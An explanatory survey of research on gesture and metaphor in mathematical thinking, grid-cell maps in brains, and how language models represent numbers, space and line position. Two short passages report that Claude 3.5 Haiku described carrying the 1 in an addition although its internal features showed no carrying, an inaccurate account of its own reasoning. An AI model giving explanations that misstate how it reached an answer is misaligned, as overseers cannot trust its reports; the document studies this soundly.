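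Researchers agree less on why watching gestures helps. An earlier study found that adults with good visual and spatial memory learned more than others only when the teacher gestured, which suggested that they used that kind of memory to process gestures. In *The Role of Verbal and Visuospatial Working Memory in Supporting Mathematics Learning*, a 2021 replication, gestures again helped adults learn, but good visual and spatial memory also helped those who saw no gestures.

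### When the hands and the words differ

Children sometimes gesture one strategy while describing another. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow give the example of a child looking at two rows with equal numbers of checkers, one of which an adult has spread out. The child says that the spread-out row now has more because "you moved them", while pointing to the first checker in each row, then the second, and so on. He is pairing off the checkers, which is a step towards understanding that the rows are still equal.

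A gesture-speech mismatch occurs when a child's gestures convey a different strategy from their words. In equation problems, a typical mismatch is to say "I added up all the numbers" while pointing only at the two that should be added. Many studies have found that children who produce mismatches are more likely to learn from a lesson than children whose gestures match their words. This holds even when both strategies are wrong, so a mismatch need not mean that the child knows the answer but can't say it. The child may be considering more than one approach and therefore be more open to a new one. An OECD chapter reports mismatches in other areas too, including among toddlers about to start combining two words.

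The prediction did not hold in Kersey's first study, although the groups were small. About 20 children produced mismatches before the lesson, and 30 gestured without producing any. Those with mismatches expressed 3.5 strategies on average, compared with 2.0 for the others, and nearly all the difference was in their gestures. But they did no better on the later tests. One possible reason is that the lesson had every child state one strategy while gesturing another, which could have helped the children who had not produced mismatches on their own to catch up.

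Lessons of this kind seem to work well. *Children Learn When Their Teacher's Gestures and Speech Differ* describes an experiment in which 160 children heard one or two strategies in speech, with a matching gesture, a different gesture or none. The children were likely to benefit from gesture only when it showed a different strategy from the one in speech. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow add that children who heard both strategies in speech made very little progress. They also report that teachers and untrained students can often pick up a strategy that a child expresses only in gesture.

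### Gesture in proof

Most of this research is about school arithmetic, which leaves open whether gesture contributes to proofs. A proof must rest on definitions, and mathematicians have deliberately removed movement from many of these. For example, continuity is now defined without reference to movement. A function f is continuous at a point a if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a.

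In *The Motion Behind the Symbols*, Tyler Marghetis and Rafael Núñez (2013) studied the gestures of mathematics graduate students as they worked on a proof. The students often gestured as if functions and limits were moving, which suggests that they pictured movement even though the formal definitions contain none. Marghetis and Núñez also describe a historical case in which the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy seems to have reasoned in terms of motion. Their evidence shows how experts think while proving, but the students were free to gesture, so it doesn't show that they needed these images. People also speak of limits as moving, and the gestures may accompany that way of talking rather than help with the proof.

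Mitchell Nathan and colleagues ran a more direct test, reported in *Actions Speak Louder with Words* (2014). Before students considered a mathematical conjecture, the researchers had them perform movements that were either related or unrelated to it. One conjecture was that any two sides of a triangle together are longer than the third. Relevant movements helped students find the key insight but did not by themselves lead to better proofs. Their proofs improved when the researchers also told them how the movements related to the mathematics.

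In a later experiment, Candace Walkington, Nathan and colleagues (2022) had 85 high-school students judge geometry conjectures after performing movements in a video game. The effect of relevant movements depended on whether the students also gestured when they explained their reasoning. These studies support Nathan's view that the body contributes more to finding an idea than to checking it. A proof of the triangle conjecture has to cover every triangle, including those that people cannot form with their arms.

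### What does these jobs for a language model

A language model cannot gesture, but it can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues included worked examples with written reasoning in the prompt, and the share of school math word problems that Google's PaLM solved rose from about 18% to 57%.

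Gesture helps people keep track of what they are holding in mind, while written steps ease a different limit in language models. A model can look back at anything in its recent text through attention, but it has a fixed number of layers to work out each token. If it must answer at once, it has to do all the steps that depend on one another in a single pass through those layers. Writing an intermediate result gives it a new pass that starts from that result. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, often added the months correctly but failed to convert a total such as 14 into February. Writing down 14 first would give it all its layers for the conversion. The closest human counterpart to these written steps is working on paper, because a written result stays in place while a gesture disappears.

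Wei and colleagues ran a test similar to the studies of meaningless hand movements. They replaced a language model's written reasoning with a row of dots, and the benefit disappeared. The benefit also disappeared when the model gave its reasoning after the answer, so the steps helped only when the model could use them to work out the answer. In Goldin-Meadow's memory experiment, by contrast, people gestured after solving the problem, and gesturing helped them on a separate task.

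Later work complicates this result. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when irrelevant text, such as numbers counting up, came before the answer. This text states no intermediate results, but the model can process the problem further at each extra token and collect the results through attention. So some models benefit slightly from irrelevant text, but the gains from written reasoning seem to come mainly from the content of the steps.

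Written steps can also introduce new ideas, as the V gesture did for children. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) measured how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning affected its answer. The researchers had the model rewrite its reasoning many times from a given sentence onward, then compared the answers it reached when that sentence changed. Sentences that planned or backtracked tended to matter more than those that calculated. In both cases, something the reasoner produces changes what it does next. The children, however, had to interpret a movement that an adult had taught them, while the model generates a sentence and then processes it as it would any other text.

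Models can also produce something like a mismatch. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, although its internal features showed no sign of carrying. But a teacher can see a child's hands, while researchers need special tools to see a model's features. The child's mismatch also predicts learning, and no such link is known for Claude's. A closer parallel may be information that a probe can read from a model before the model uses it, as Xun found in Pythia. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model with such information learns the related ability faster in further training.

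A model trained only on text has no obvious counterpart to simulated action. It can describe picking up two number tiles and placing them over a blank, but it has no motor system that the description could reactivate. Training on images might add some spatial structure, as the Chameleon experiments suggest, but not experience of moving.

Gesture and written steps also differ in how they lead to lasting learning. A child who practises the V gesture may still solve the problems a month later. A model's written steps do not change its weights, so it starts a new conversation without them. They can have a lasting effect if developers train the model on them. In *STaR*, Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the attempts that led to correct answers. Repeating this improved its performance on new questions. The training rewards steps that lead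 to right answers, whether or not they show an observer how the model reached those answers.

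## Conceptual metaphor and knowledge of the senses

Winter and Yoshimi report that English speakers tend to pinch their fingers together when they talk about "tiny numbers" and move their hands upwards when they talk about "high numbers". Both the words and the gestures represent numbers as having a size or a position. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist Lakoff and the psychologist Núñez argue that people also think about numbers this way, and that they understand mathematics, including calculus and infinite sets, by borrowing the structure of physical experience.

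They call this kind of borrowing a conceptual metaphor, a systematic mapping from a familiar domain onto an abstract one that carries over inferences as well as words. The book's second chapter, *A Brief Introduction to the Cognitive Science of the Embodied Mind* (2000), starts with emotional states. Someone deep in a depression is far from being out of it, just as someone deep in a forest is far from its edge. The chapter treats logic the same way. If a ring is in a box and the box is in a drawer, the ring is in the drawer. Replacing the containers with categories gives a rule of reasoning: if Rex is a poodle and all poodles are dogs, Rex is a dog. On their account, people start with the spatial version and derive the logical one from it.

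Lakoff and Núñez propose four "grounding" metaphors for arithmetic. Collecting objects into piles gives meaning to "take two from five", and building objects out of parts gives meaning to "five is made up of two plus three". Laying measuring sticks end to end turns lengths into numbers. The diagonal of a square is also a length, so this metaphor includes numbers such as √2, which no fraction equals. Walking along a path turns numbers into places. "Linking" metaphors then connect one branch of mathematics to another, as when the nineteenth-century logician George Boole treated combining classes as a kind of addition. Lakoff and Núñez think that following these links back far enough leads to something people do with their bodies.

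In their preface, Lakoff and Núñez list beliefs that they call the "romance" of mathematics, including the belief that reason needs no body, so machines can in principle think. They conclude that every part of the romance appears to be false. In the interview *Philosophy in the Flesh*, Lakoff (1999) went further and said that everything people can understand is "made possible by, and limited by" their bodies, brains and dealings with the world. Language models have since proved major theorems without ever having walked or collected anything. Even if the theory is right about people, models may be able to get from text what people get from their bodies.

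### Arithmetic as a walk

The more laws of arithmetic follow from a metaphor, the more of arithmetic it explains. *Metaphorical Reasoning* (Chiu, 2002) works out the walking metaphor entry by entry. In this metaphor, the walker starts at a point on a line, facing right.

| Walking | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| The starting point | 0 |
| The place A steps to the right of the start | The positive number A |
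| The place A steps to the left of the start | The negative number −A |
| The distance from the start | The absolute value |
| One place is to the right of another | One number is greater than another |
| Walk A steps forward | Add A |
| Walk A steps backward | Add −A |
| Turn round and walk B steps | Subtract B |
| Take M steps, each of length N | Multiply M by N |

Several laws of arithmetic follow from what any walker knows. Three steps and then four lead to the same place as four steps and then three, so 3 + 4 = 4 + 3. The order matters if the walker turns round in between. Three steps out and five back end at −2, while five out and three back end at 2, so 3 − 5 and 5 − 3 differ. Walking backward leads to the same place as turning round and walking forward, so adding −5 is the same as subtracting 5. The metaphor also covers subtracting a negative number, which puzzles many pupils. For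 7 − (−2), the walker goes to 7, turns to face left and takes two steps backward, ending at 9.

The walk also explains why mathematicians leave division by zero undefined. Dividing 4 by 0 means finding how many steps of zero length lead from the start to 4, and no number of steps is enough. Dividing 0 by 0 is undefined for a different reason, because any number of such steps ends at 0 and so there is no single answer.

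The other metaphors cover less of arithmetic. In *Embodying Arithmetic*, Lawler and Breck (1998) discuss an earlier version of the theory and note that collecting and building work only for the natural numbers. Zero is a problem because an empty pile is the absence of a collection, whereas a walker's starting point is a place like any other. Negative numbers are a bigger problem because a pile can't contain minus three stones.

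### Where the walk needs help

Multiplication is harder to derive from walking. Fourteen strides of length 31 lead to the same place as 31 strides of length 14, but walking doesn't explain why. Lawler and Breck point out that one number is a distance and the other is how many times the walker repeats it. They repair the metaphor by giving the path a width. The walker covers a strip one unit wide and 31 units long, then steps sideways and covers another, until there are 14 strips. The resulting rectangle contains the same number of unit squares whichever side the walker starts from. This explains the commutative law, but it relies on area, which was not part of the original metaphor.

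A negative multiplier is harder to represent as walking. For 5 × (−2), the walker takes five backward strides of length 2 and arrives at −10. But (−2) × 5 calls for minus two strides, which is impossible. Chiu adds the rule that the walker turns around first if the number of strides is negative. Lakoff and Núñez have the walker do the positive multiplication and then move to the mirror-image point on the other side of zero. Both rules give −10, and both give a positive answer when two negative numbers are multiplied.

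Walking doesn't suggest either rule. People adopt them so that the order of multiplication doesn't matter and (−2) × 5 equals 5 × (−2). So they must already want this law to hold before they can extend the metaphor to fit it. This is a problem for the claim that the laws come from the metaphor, but not for the weaker claim that the metaphor makes them easier to grasp.

Chiu also tested how people use these metaphors. Twelve children aged 12 or 13 and twelve mathematically talented students at an elite American university worked out a day's gains and losses from trading metals, a problem with many negative numbers. Chiu counted a calculation as metaphorical only if the person brought in a different situation and drew an inference from it, for example by bouncing a pen along a line. The children did this 3.67 times each on average, and the university students 0.25 times. The children got 41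 of 44 metaphorical calculations right (93%), compared with 174 of 215 others (81%). The metaphorical ones took almost twice as long (5.8 seconds against 3.0).

Chiu then asked everyone to make sense of six expressions, such as −5 + 8, and the pattern reversed. The adults gave 7.0 metaphorical explanations on average and the children 2.25. The adults talked about debts, journeys, and positive and negative objects that cancel out, but they had hardly used these ideas when calculating.

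The study is small, and the children chose when to use a metaphor, so they may have used one on problems they already partly understood. Still, the adults calculated one way and explained it another, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added by a different method. People who explain arithmetic with a metaphor may not have used it to get the answer. The adults could fall back on their metaphors if they forgot a rule, but nobody has shown that Claude could use its explanation that way.

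### Infinity as a finished process

Infinity looks like the hardest case for a theory that starts from the body, because nobody has encountered an infinite thing. Lakoff and Núñez distinguish potential infinity, a process that goes on without end, like counting, from actual infinity, which treats the result as a finished object, such as the set of all whole numbers. They think people understand the first literally and the second through what they call the Basic Metaphor of Infinity. In this metaphor, people take the last stage of a repetitive job, such as writing a stack of thank-you cards, and project it onto a process that has no last stage. For example, the sums 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never stop, yet people speak of 1 as the place where they end up. Lakoff and Núñez claim that the same metaphor underlies limits, infinite sets and the points at infinity where parallel lines meet.

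Winter and Yoshimi find the idea appealing but know of no experiment that tests it directly. Pogonowski (2017), in *On Conceptual Metaphors In Mathematics*, raises the more basic objection that the metaphor implies a final result even where none exists. His example is infinite series, or endless sums, some of which diverge, meaning that the running total eventually passes any number. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … diverges so slowly that its total after a million terms is only about 14.4.

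Dividing each term of the harmonic series by the running total so far gives a series that diverges more slowly. Its terms are 1, then 1/2 divided by 1 1/2, then 1/3 divided by 1 5/6, and so on, and after a million terms its sum is only about 3.6. The same step can be repeated on each new series without end. Under the metaphor, this endless process should have a final result, the most slowly diverging series of all. No such series exists, because the same step would turn it into a slower one.

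Defenders can fairly reply that the metaphor describes how people imagine infinite objects, and that proving those objects exist is a separate task. But if proof has to decide which imagined objects exist, the metaphor cannot be the source of the mathematics. A reasoner who worked without the metaphor would then lose only a guide to what is worth proving.

### Whether the metaphor does the thinking

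People can say that prices "rise" without picturing upward movement, just as they say "sunrise" without believing that the sun moves round the earth. Supporters of the theory therefore look for evidence beyond the words themselves, much of which Winter and Yoshimi review. People judging the sentence "more runs were being scored this game" respond faster with an upper button than with a lower one, and the reverse is true for "less runs". People comparing 2 and 8 are faster when the 8 is in larger type. People reaching for blocks of identical size open their hands wider when the number printed on the block is larger. Readers who see crime described as a beast recommend different policies from those who see it described as a virus.

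These results make it hard to maintain that the metaphors are only figures of speech, but they don't show that people need them. Barsalou himself argued in 1999 that someone who knew only that anger is like hot liquid bursting from a container would not understand anger. He added that nobody can map a concrete domain onto an abstract one that has no content yet. Some defenders answer that metaphors were always meant to be partial and to fill gaps in concepts that people already have. Winter and Yoshimi think this answer reduces the strong theory to the claim that metaphor merely helps. *Cognitive Linguistics and the Concept(s) of Number*, a later handbook chapter, also makes a softer claim, that number concepts rely "in part" on metaphor and on picturing static things as if they moved.

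Mathematicians have another reason for doubt, since their formal definitions make no reference to movement. Lakoff and Núñez reply that a definition is only a string of symbols until somebody understands it, and that the nineteenth-century project of basing calculus on numbers alone also relied on metaphors. *Dynamic Construals, Static Formalisms* (Marghetis and Núñez, 2009) supports this with the moving gestures that mathematicians make while proving. But proof-checking programs apply these definitions correctly without representing movement, so a proof can be correct without the metaphors even if people need them to understand it.

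Reviewers were also divided on the book itself. According to American Scientist (2001), it succeeded to a considerable extent in launching a cognitive science of mathematics but was "marred by serious mathematical errors". Pogonowski complains that it covers the mathematics of elementary textbooks, and asks how metaphors could have produced notions such as randomness or the exotic sphere.

Philosophers mostly object to a different claim, that the only mathematics is the mathematics in human minds. Winter and Yoshimi argue that facts about how people think about numbers are compatible with every major view of what numbers are. They also object that if mathematics consists of human ways of thinking, "2 + 2 = 4" might be false for creatures with different minds. They suggest that Lakoff and Núñez could avoid this problem by stressing another part of their account, that mathematicians keep adjusting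 their ideas to fit regularities in the physical world. Beings with different bodies should then arrive at similar mathematics. If so, a system with no body could also arrive at it, provided it learned about the same regularities in some other way.

### Sentences and moving hands

The theory of conceptual metaphor is part of a wider research programme whose supporters claim that people understand language partly by simulating what it describes. One of the programme's best-known results is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People indicated whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. They responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as pulling a hand back for "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9% of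 the average response time. According to *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"*, the effect matters for metaphor because it appeared with abstract sentences as well as concrete ones.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. Each participant held down the middle key of a keyboard turned sideways and heard a sentence. A coloured square showed whether to press a key near the body or one further away if the sentence made sense. The main measure was how soon the participant let go of the middle key. The team decided in advance that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to support the theory, and that one above 100 milliseconds would agree with the earlier results.

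The analysis included 1,278 people. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

Supporters have answered that the procedure was complicated. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a 2023 consensus paper, points out that participants had to decide on every trial whether to respond, and that the direction could change each time. It also reports that individual results within almost every laboratory formed two clusters, one positive and one negative, which might mean that two opposite bodily effects cancelled each other out.

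The design may offer a simpler explanation. Each participant heard any given sentence in only one condition, so one group's matching sentences were another group's mismatching ones. The recordings varied in length, with a standard deviation of 212 milliseconds, so two random sets of 20 such sentences would typically differ in average length by around 67 milliseconds. Because timing began at the start of each sentence, this difference would make one group seem to show the effect and the other its opposite. Comparing the two groups in the published data would show whether this happened.

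Even if the effect were reliable, people might be reacting only to the last words, such as "to you", without simulating the whole event, a possibility raised in *Sentence-based mental simulations*. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension*, from 2025, describes the effect as unstable, particularly for sentences about other people. The replication removes one of the most-cited pieces of evidence that understanding language engages the body. It weakens the theory of mathematical metaphor less, because the participants were not doing mathematics.

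### A reader with no body

A language model will readily write that the numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 "approach" zero. On a strict reading of Lakoff and Núñez, the model is repeating the wording of people who have approached things. Alternatively, text may also transmit the mapping from movement to numbers, because people describe movement in great detail and describe numbers in the same terms. A model could learn the structure of paths from travel writing and apply it to arithmetic. *Language writ large*, a 2025 paper in the form of a dialogue with ChatGPT, similarly suggests that although models have no sensory or motor experience, very large quantities of language may contain constraints that partly make up for this lack.

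A third possibility is that the model learns the structure of numbers from sentences and sums about numbers, with no help from movement. It would then seem to have the metaphor because numbers and movement happen to have the same structure.

Interventions could test whether a model reasons about numbers by way of paths, which good answers alone cannot show. Suppose researchers used only stories about journeys to find the direction in a model's hidden states that tracks how far along a path a traveller is. They could then push the hidden states along that direction while the model added 36 and 59. The answer should get larger if the model reasons about numbers by way of paths, and should not change systematically if it keeps numbers and journeys apart. Researchers could also remove all sentences that describe numbers in terms of movement from the training text, just as Karkada and colleagues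 deleted sentences about months. If a model trained on the remaining text reasoned about limits as well as one trained on all of it, it would not have needed the metaphor.

Mistakes would also be informative, because a thinker who uses a metaphor should go wrong where it breaks down. Chiu gives the example of someone who thinks of prime numbers as primary colours and concludes that there are only finitely many. Similarly, thinking of a sequence as approaching its limit suggests that it never gets there, but every term of the sequence 5, 5, 5, … equals its limit, 5. Textbooks warn against this mistake, though, so a model might have learned the warning along with the metaphor.

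The evidence on plain addition counts against the walking metaphor, because GPT-J adds mainly with circular representations of numbers rather than with its number line. When Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions, it does the reverse of what conceptual metaphor theory describes. It uses its machinery for numbers to reason about time, which people know from experience.

Experiments on spatial language have found more similarity between models and people. In *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, Philipp Wicke and Lennart Wachowiak (2024) repeated three psychological experiments on image schemas. These are the recurring spatial patterns, such as containers and paths, from which Lakoff and Núñez build their metaphors. The models' answers correlated with people's but were more extreme, and models that also processed images matched people less well. These results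 show that text conveys which spatial patterns go with which words. A model that had learned only the wording could give the same answers, so the experiments cannot decide between the readings.

Results also depend on how researchers question the models. In another set of experiments, 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, and their lists differed widely from people's in how much they drew on experience. When the models rated concepts on scales for such experience, their ratings were much closer to people's. Some internal features of Google's Gemma models also tracked these scales. So models seem to have information about how people experience abstract concepts that they don't use unless asked.

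### What text conveys about the senses

If text passes on the content of bodily experience, models should also know what things look, smell and feel like to people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this by comparing models' ratings of about 4,442 words with two large collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each concept through each sense and through moving different parts of the body, such as the hands, mouth and legs.

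Language models agreed with people most on non-sensory qualities, less on sensory ones and only minimally on movement. Chalmers expected this gap for bodily actions. The pattern also fits the idea that people learn what "kick" means partly by kicking.

Xu and colleagues compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The image-trained models were more like people on the dimensions related to vision. They were also newer and more capable, which may explain some of the improvement, but greater general capability would not obviously favour vision, so image training probably contributed. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest that such comparisons could separate what language contributes to concepts from what each sense contributes, which is nearly impossible in people because they have both from birth.

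The ratings may understate what the models know. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a 2026 paper, cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings considerably improved a model's ratings of sensory and motor strength. A few thousand numbers cannot give a model the experience of smelling or kicking, so the training taught the model either to report information it already had or to copy how people tend to use the scales. The human ratings are also an imperfect measure because they are people's opinions about their experience, and a model could match them perfectly without having any experience.

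Text conveys a lot about perception. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, tastes, consonants and musical timbres, all described in text. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six cases. From the ratings alone, the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together even though one is higher. GPT-4 also reproduced differences in how English and Russian speakers name colours.

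Marjieh and colleagues found that learning from images did not particularly improve GPT-4's judgements of colour, which seems to conflict with what Xu and colleagues found, but the two tasks are different. People have written a great deal about which colours are alike, from paint catalogues to physics textbooks, so pictures may add little. Hardly anyone writes down how strongly they see, rather than hear, a thunderstorm when they think of one. Text seems to convey how sensations relate to one another much better than it conveys how much each one contributes to a concept.

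The distinction matters for arithmetic. Lakoff and Núñez trace arithmetic to gathering, building, measuring and walking, all of which involve moving the body, and movement is where models resemble people least. Yet every entry in Chiu's table concerns a place, an order, a distance or a direction, and people describe all of these well in words. No entry depends on what it feels like to balance or get tired, so a reader who had never walked could still learn the whole table.

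## Maps of space and of ideas in brains and in models

Mammals have neurons that specialise in tracking where the animal is. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found neurons in rats that fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. These place cells are in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is also important for memory. One may fire near a corner of a box and another halfway along a wall, so researchers who record enough of them can tell where the rat is. When the rat enters a different room, or when the smell of a familiar one changes, some or all of the cells may start firing in different places.

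In 2005, May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their students discovered grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. A grid cell fires when a rat is at any of many locations, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neighbouring cells have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted. Other groups of cells have wider or narrower spacing. When one cell fires, the rat could be at any point of that cell's lattice, but the combined firing of cells with different spacings narrows down the location. GPT-J's circles for numbers work in a similar way.

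Boundary cells fire when a wall or edge is at a certain distance and direction from the animal.

Grid cells fire in the same kind of lattice pattern across any floor, whatever is on it. Some neuroscientists therefore propose that the brain can also use this pattern to map ideas that vary along two dimensions, such as the price and quality of a product. If they are right, the brain's navigation system also organises abstract knowledge and so provides a spatial scaffold for thought.

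### A six-fold signal

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the combined activity of very many neurons. In 2010, Christian Doeller, Caswell Barry and Neil Burgess looked for grid cells with fMRI by using the symmetry of the lattice. A triangular lattice has three axes at 60 degrees to one another, so someone who turns through a full circle faces along an axis six times. If brain activity depends on whether people are moving along an axis, it should rise and fall six times:

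signal(θ) = a + b × cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the lattice in that person's brain, a is the average signal and b is the strength of the effect. If φ is 10 degrees, the signal should peak at 10, 70, 130, 190, 250 and 310 degrees and be lowest halfway between. Researchers estimate φ from half of the data, then check whether the signal in the other half is stronger along the predicted axes. They use separate halves because an angle fitted to random noise will always seem to explain that noise. They also test for other numbers of peaks, which should not fit the data.

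Doeller and colleagues found the six-fold pattern while people moved around a virtual arena. It was clearest in the right entorhinal cortex but also appeared in several regions not expected to contain grid cells. Patterns with four or eight peaks did not fit the data.

### A map of bird shapes

Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens used this method in 2016 to test whether the signal also appears when people think about something other than space. They used drawings of a bird whose neck and legs varied in length. Each bird is a point on a plane, with neck length along one axis and leg length along the other. A bird whose neck and legs grow at the same rate moves diagonally across the plane, and one whose legs alone grow moves along the leg axis.

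Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020), in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, describe an experiment in which people first watched birds change shape and learned which shapes went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined it continuing to change in the same way for four more, and then chose the symbol it would have reached. The fMRI signal peaked at six directions of change, in regions that overlapped with those active during real navigation. The orientation of this six-peaked pattern, φ, was also consistent between scans on the same day and between scans more than a week apart.

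The brain map that showed these regions is weaker evidence than it looks. Constantinescu (2016) explains in *Identifying hexagonally symmetric signals across the whole brain*, a set of notes published with the data, that the statistical test behind the map was probably biased towards finding an effect. The team used the map only to choose regions for further analysis, and then tested whether the angle from one scan matched the angle from another. For example, they took the angle from a region at the front of the brain in one session and tested it on a second session less than half an hour later. A bias that inflates the strength of a signal would not make independent scans agree on its angle, so this test is much more convincing than the map.

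It is less clear that grid cells produce the signal. If the lattices of many cells cover the floor evenly, their total activity should be the same in every direction. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* reports simulations of several ways six peaks could still arise. The best explanation was that some cells also respond to the direction the animal faces, and that their preferred directions line up with the lattice. The size of the effect also depended considerably on the route people took. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* adds that such experiments use very few features, so their results may not extend to less constrained thinking.

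People could also solve the bird task without a map, by tracking the neck and the legs separately and comparing each with the birds they remembered. Nobody disrupted the six-fold signal to see whether people then made more mistakes.

### Later searches for the signal

Later studies have found the signal in other tasks, but not always in the same place. In *Spatially Periodic Computation in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal Circuit During Navigation*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025) had 33 people stretch and shrink two parts of an invented object until it matched a target, without knowing that the two lengths formed a plane. Over a full circle of directions in that plane, the signal in the right entorhinal cortex peaked six times, and patterns with three, four, five or seven peaks did not fit. The signal in the hippocampus peaked three times, and people's performance rose and fell in step with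 it. This links the code to behaviour, but only as a correlation.

Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, scanned the brains of 18 people as they watched one facial expression turn into another or read two phrases in a row. The study treated each change as a movement across a plane on which emotions are placed by how pleasant and how intense they are. Patterns of activity at the front of the brain were more alike for pairs of changes that both aligned with a grid-like lattice on this plane (a correlation of 0.080) than for pairs in which only one did (0.073). The difference was tiny but statistically reliable, and it did not appear when the analysis assumed a different number of signal peaks across directions. The lattice angle estimated from phrases also fit the data for faces, and vice versa. The entorhinal cortex showed no such signal,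 perhaps because the scanner measured that region less well.

Kaya and colleagues found no six-fold pattern for vowels, which also vary along two main dimensions, roughly how open the mouth is and how far forward the tongue is. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 22 Italian speakers listening to 30 artificial vowel glides. The responses seemed to follow the sensory features of the sounds. The glides lasted only a quarter of a second, so people may have had too little time to treat them as movement through a space.

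In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, people transferred what they had learned to a rotated version of a task. A grid-like signal in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, also rotated, but it lagged behind the change in behaviour. A signal that guided the transfer should change at least as fast as behaviour, so this one apparently did not guide it, though another may have. Together, the studies make it likely that the brain sometimes represents ideas in a map-like form, but they leave open whether people need the map to reason.

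### Maps of places, grids and game boards

Language models learn about places from text rather than by visiting them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures, artworks and news stories. They trained linear probes to predict each one's coordinates or date from the model's hidden states. In the largest model, the probe for places around the world explained about 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The probe for places in New York City did much worse. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole region out of a probe's training data, the probe tended to put that region's places in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe learns to convert it to latitude and longitude.

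A language model's map of places could come from simple patterns in text. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that one can estimate roughly where American cities are just from how often newspapers mention them together. The theory that Karkada and colleagues use to explain the circle of months also covers places, since texts mention nearby places together more often. A model that has such a map might still answer "Is Oslo north of Rome?" from remembered sentences, without using the map.

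The clearest evidence that a model uses an internal map comes from a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no picture of the board. Using probes, the researchers could identify which squares each player held from the model's internal activity. When they changed the model's representation of a square, its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This tested whether the map affected the model's predictions, but the model had been trained only on Othello.

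Ordinary language models also form layouts from descriptions. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Matthieu Tehenan and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences about where objects were relative to one another. The researchers could read the objects' positions from the models' hidden states, and they used interventions to test whether the models relied on those positions. They concluded that language models encode a simple linear model of space.

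Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird". They had arranged the words on a square grid, without showing it to the model, and wrote the list by stepping from each word to a neighbouring one. As the list grew longer, the model's hidden states for the words came to form the same grid. The model need not recognise a grid for this to happen, because the hidden states of words with the same neighbours will become similar if attention mixes some of the previous word into each one.

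In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Michael Lepori and colleagues found that open models often failed at simple tasks that depended on a new layout of this kind, even when their hidden states contained it. A model can also give good answers without having a coherent map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on taxi routes in New York City, and it gave valid directions nearly every time. But the map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

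### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Researchers have traced in more detail how a model keeps track of its position in a line of text. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text must predict where each line ends. A person writing on a card can see its edge, but a language model receives a list of tokens without margin marks or character counts.

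In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

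Claude first has to count the characters since the last line break. Each token's starting list of numbers includes information about its length. In the first layer, five attention heads estimate the count. One of them attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The timing of this shift roughly indicates how many tokens the line has so far. The head in effect multiplies that number by four, the typical length of a token, and adjusts for longer or shorter tokens. Other heads shift earlier or later in the line. The heads' combined output accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count, and heads in the second layer raise this to 97%.

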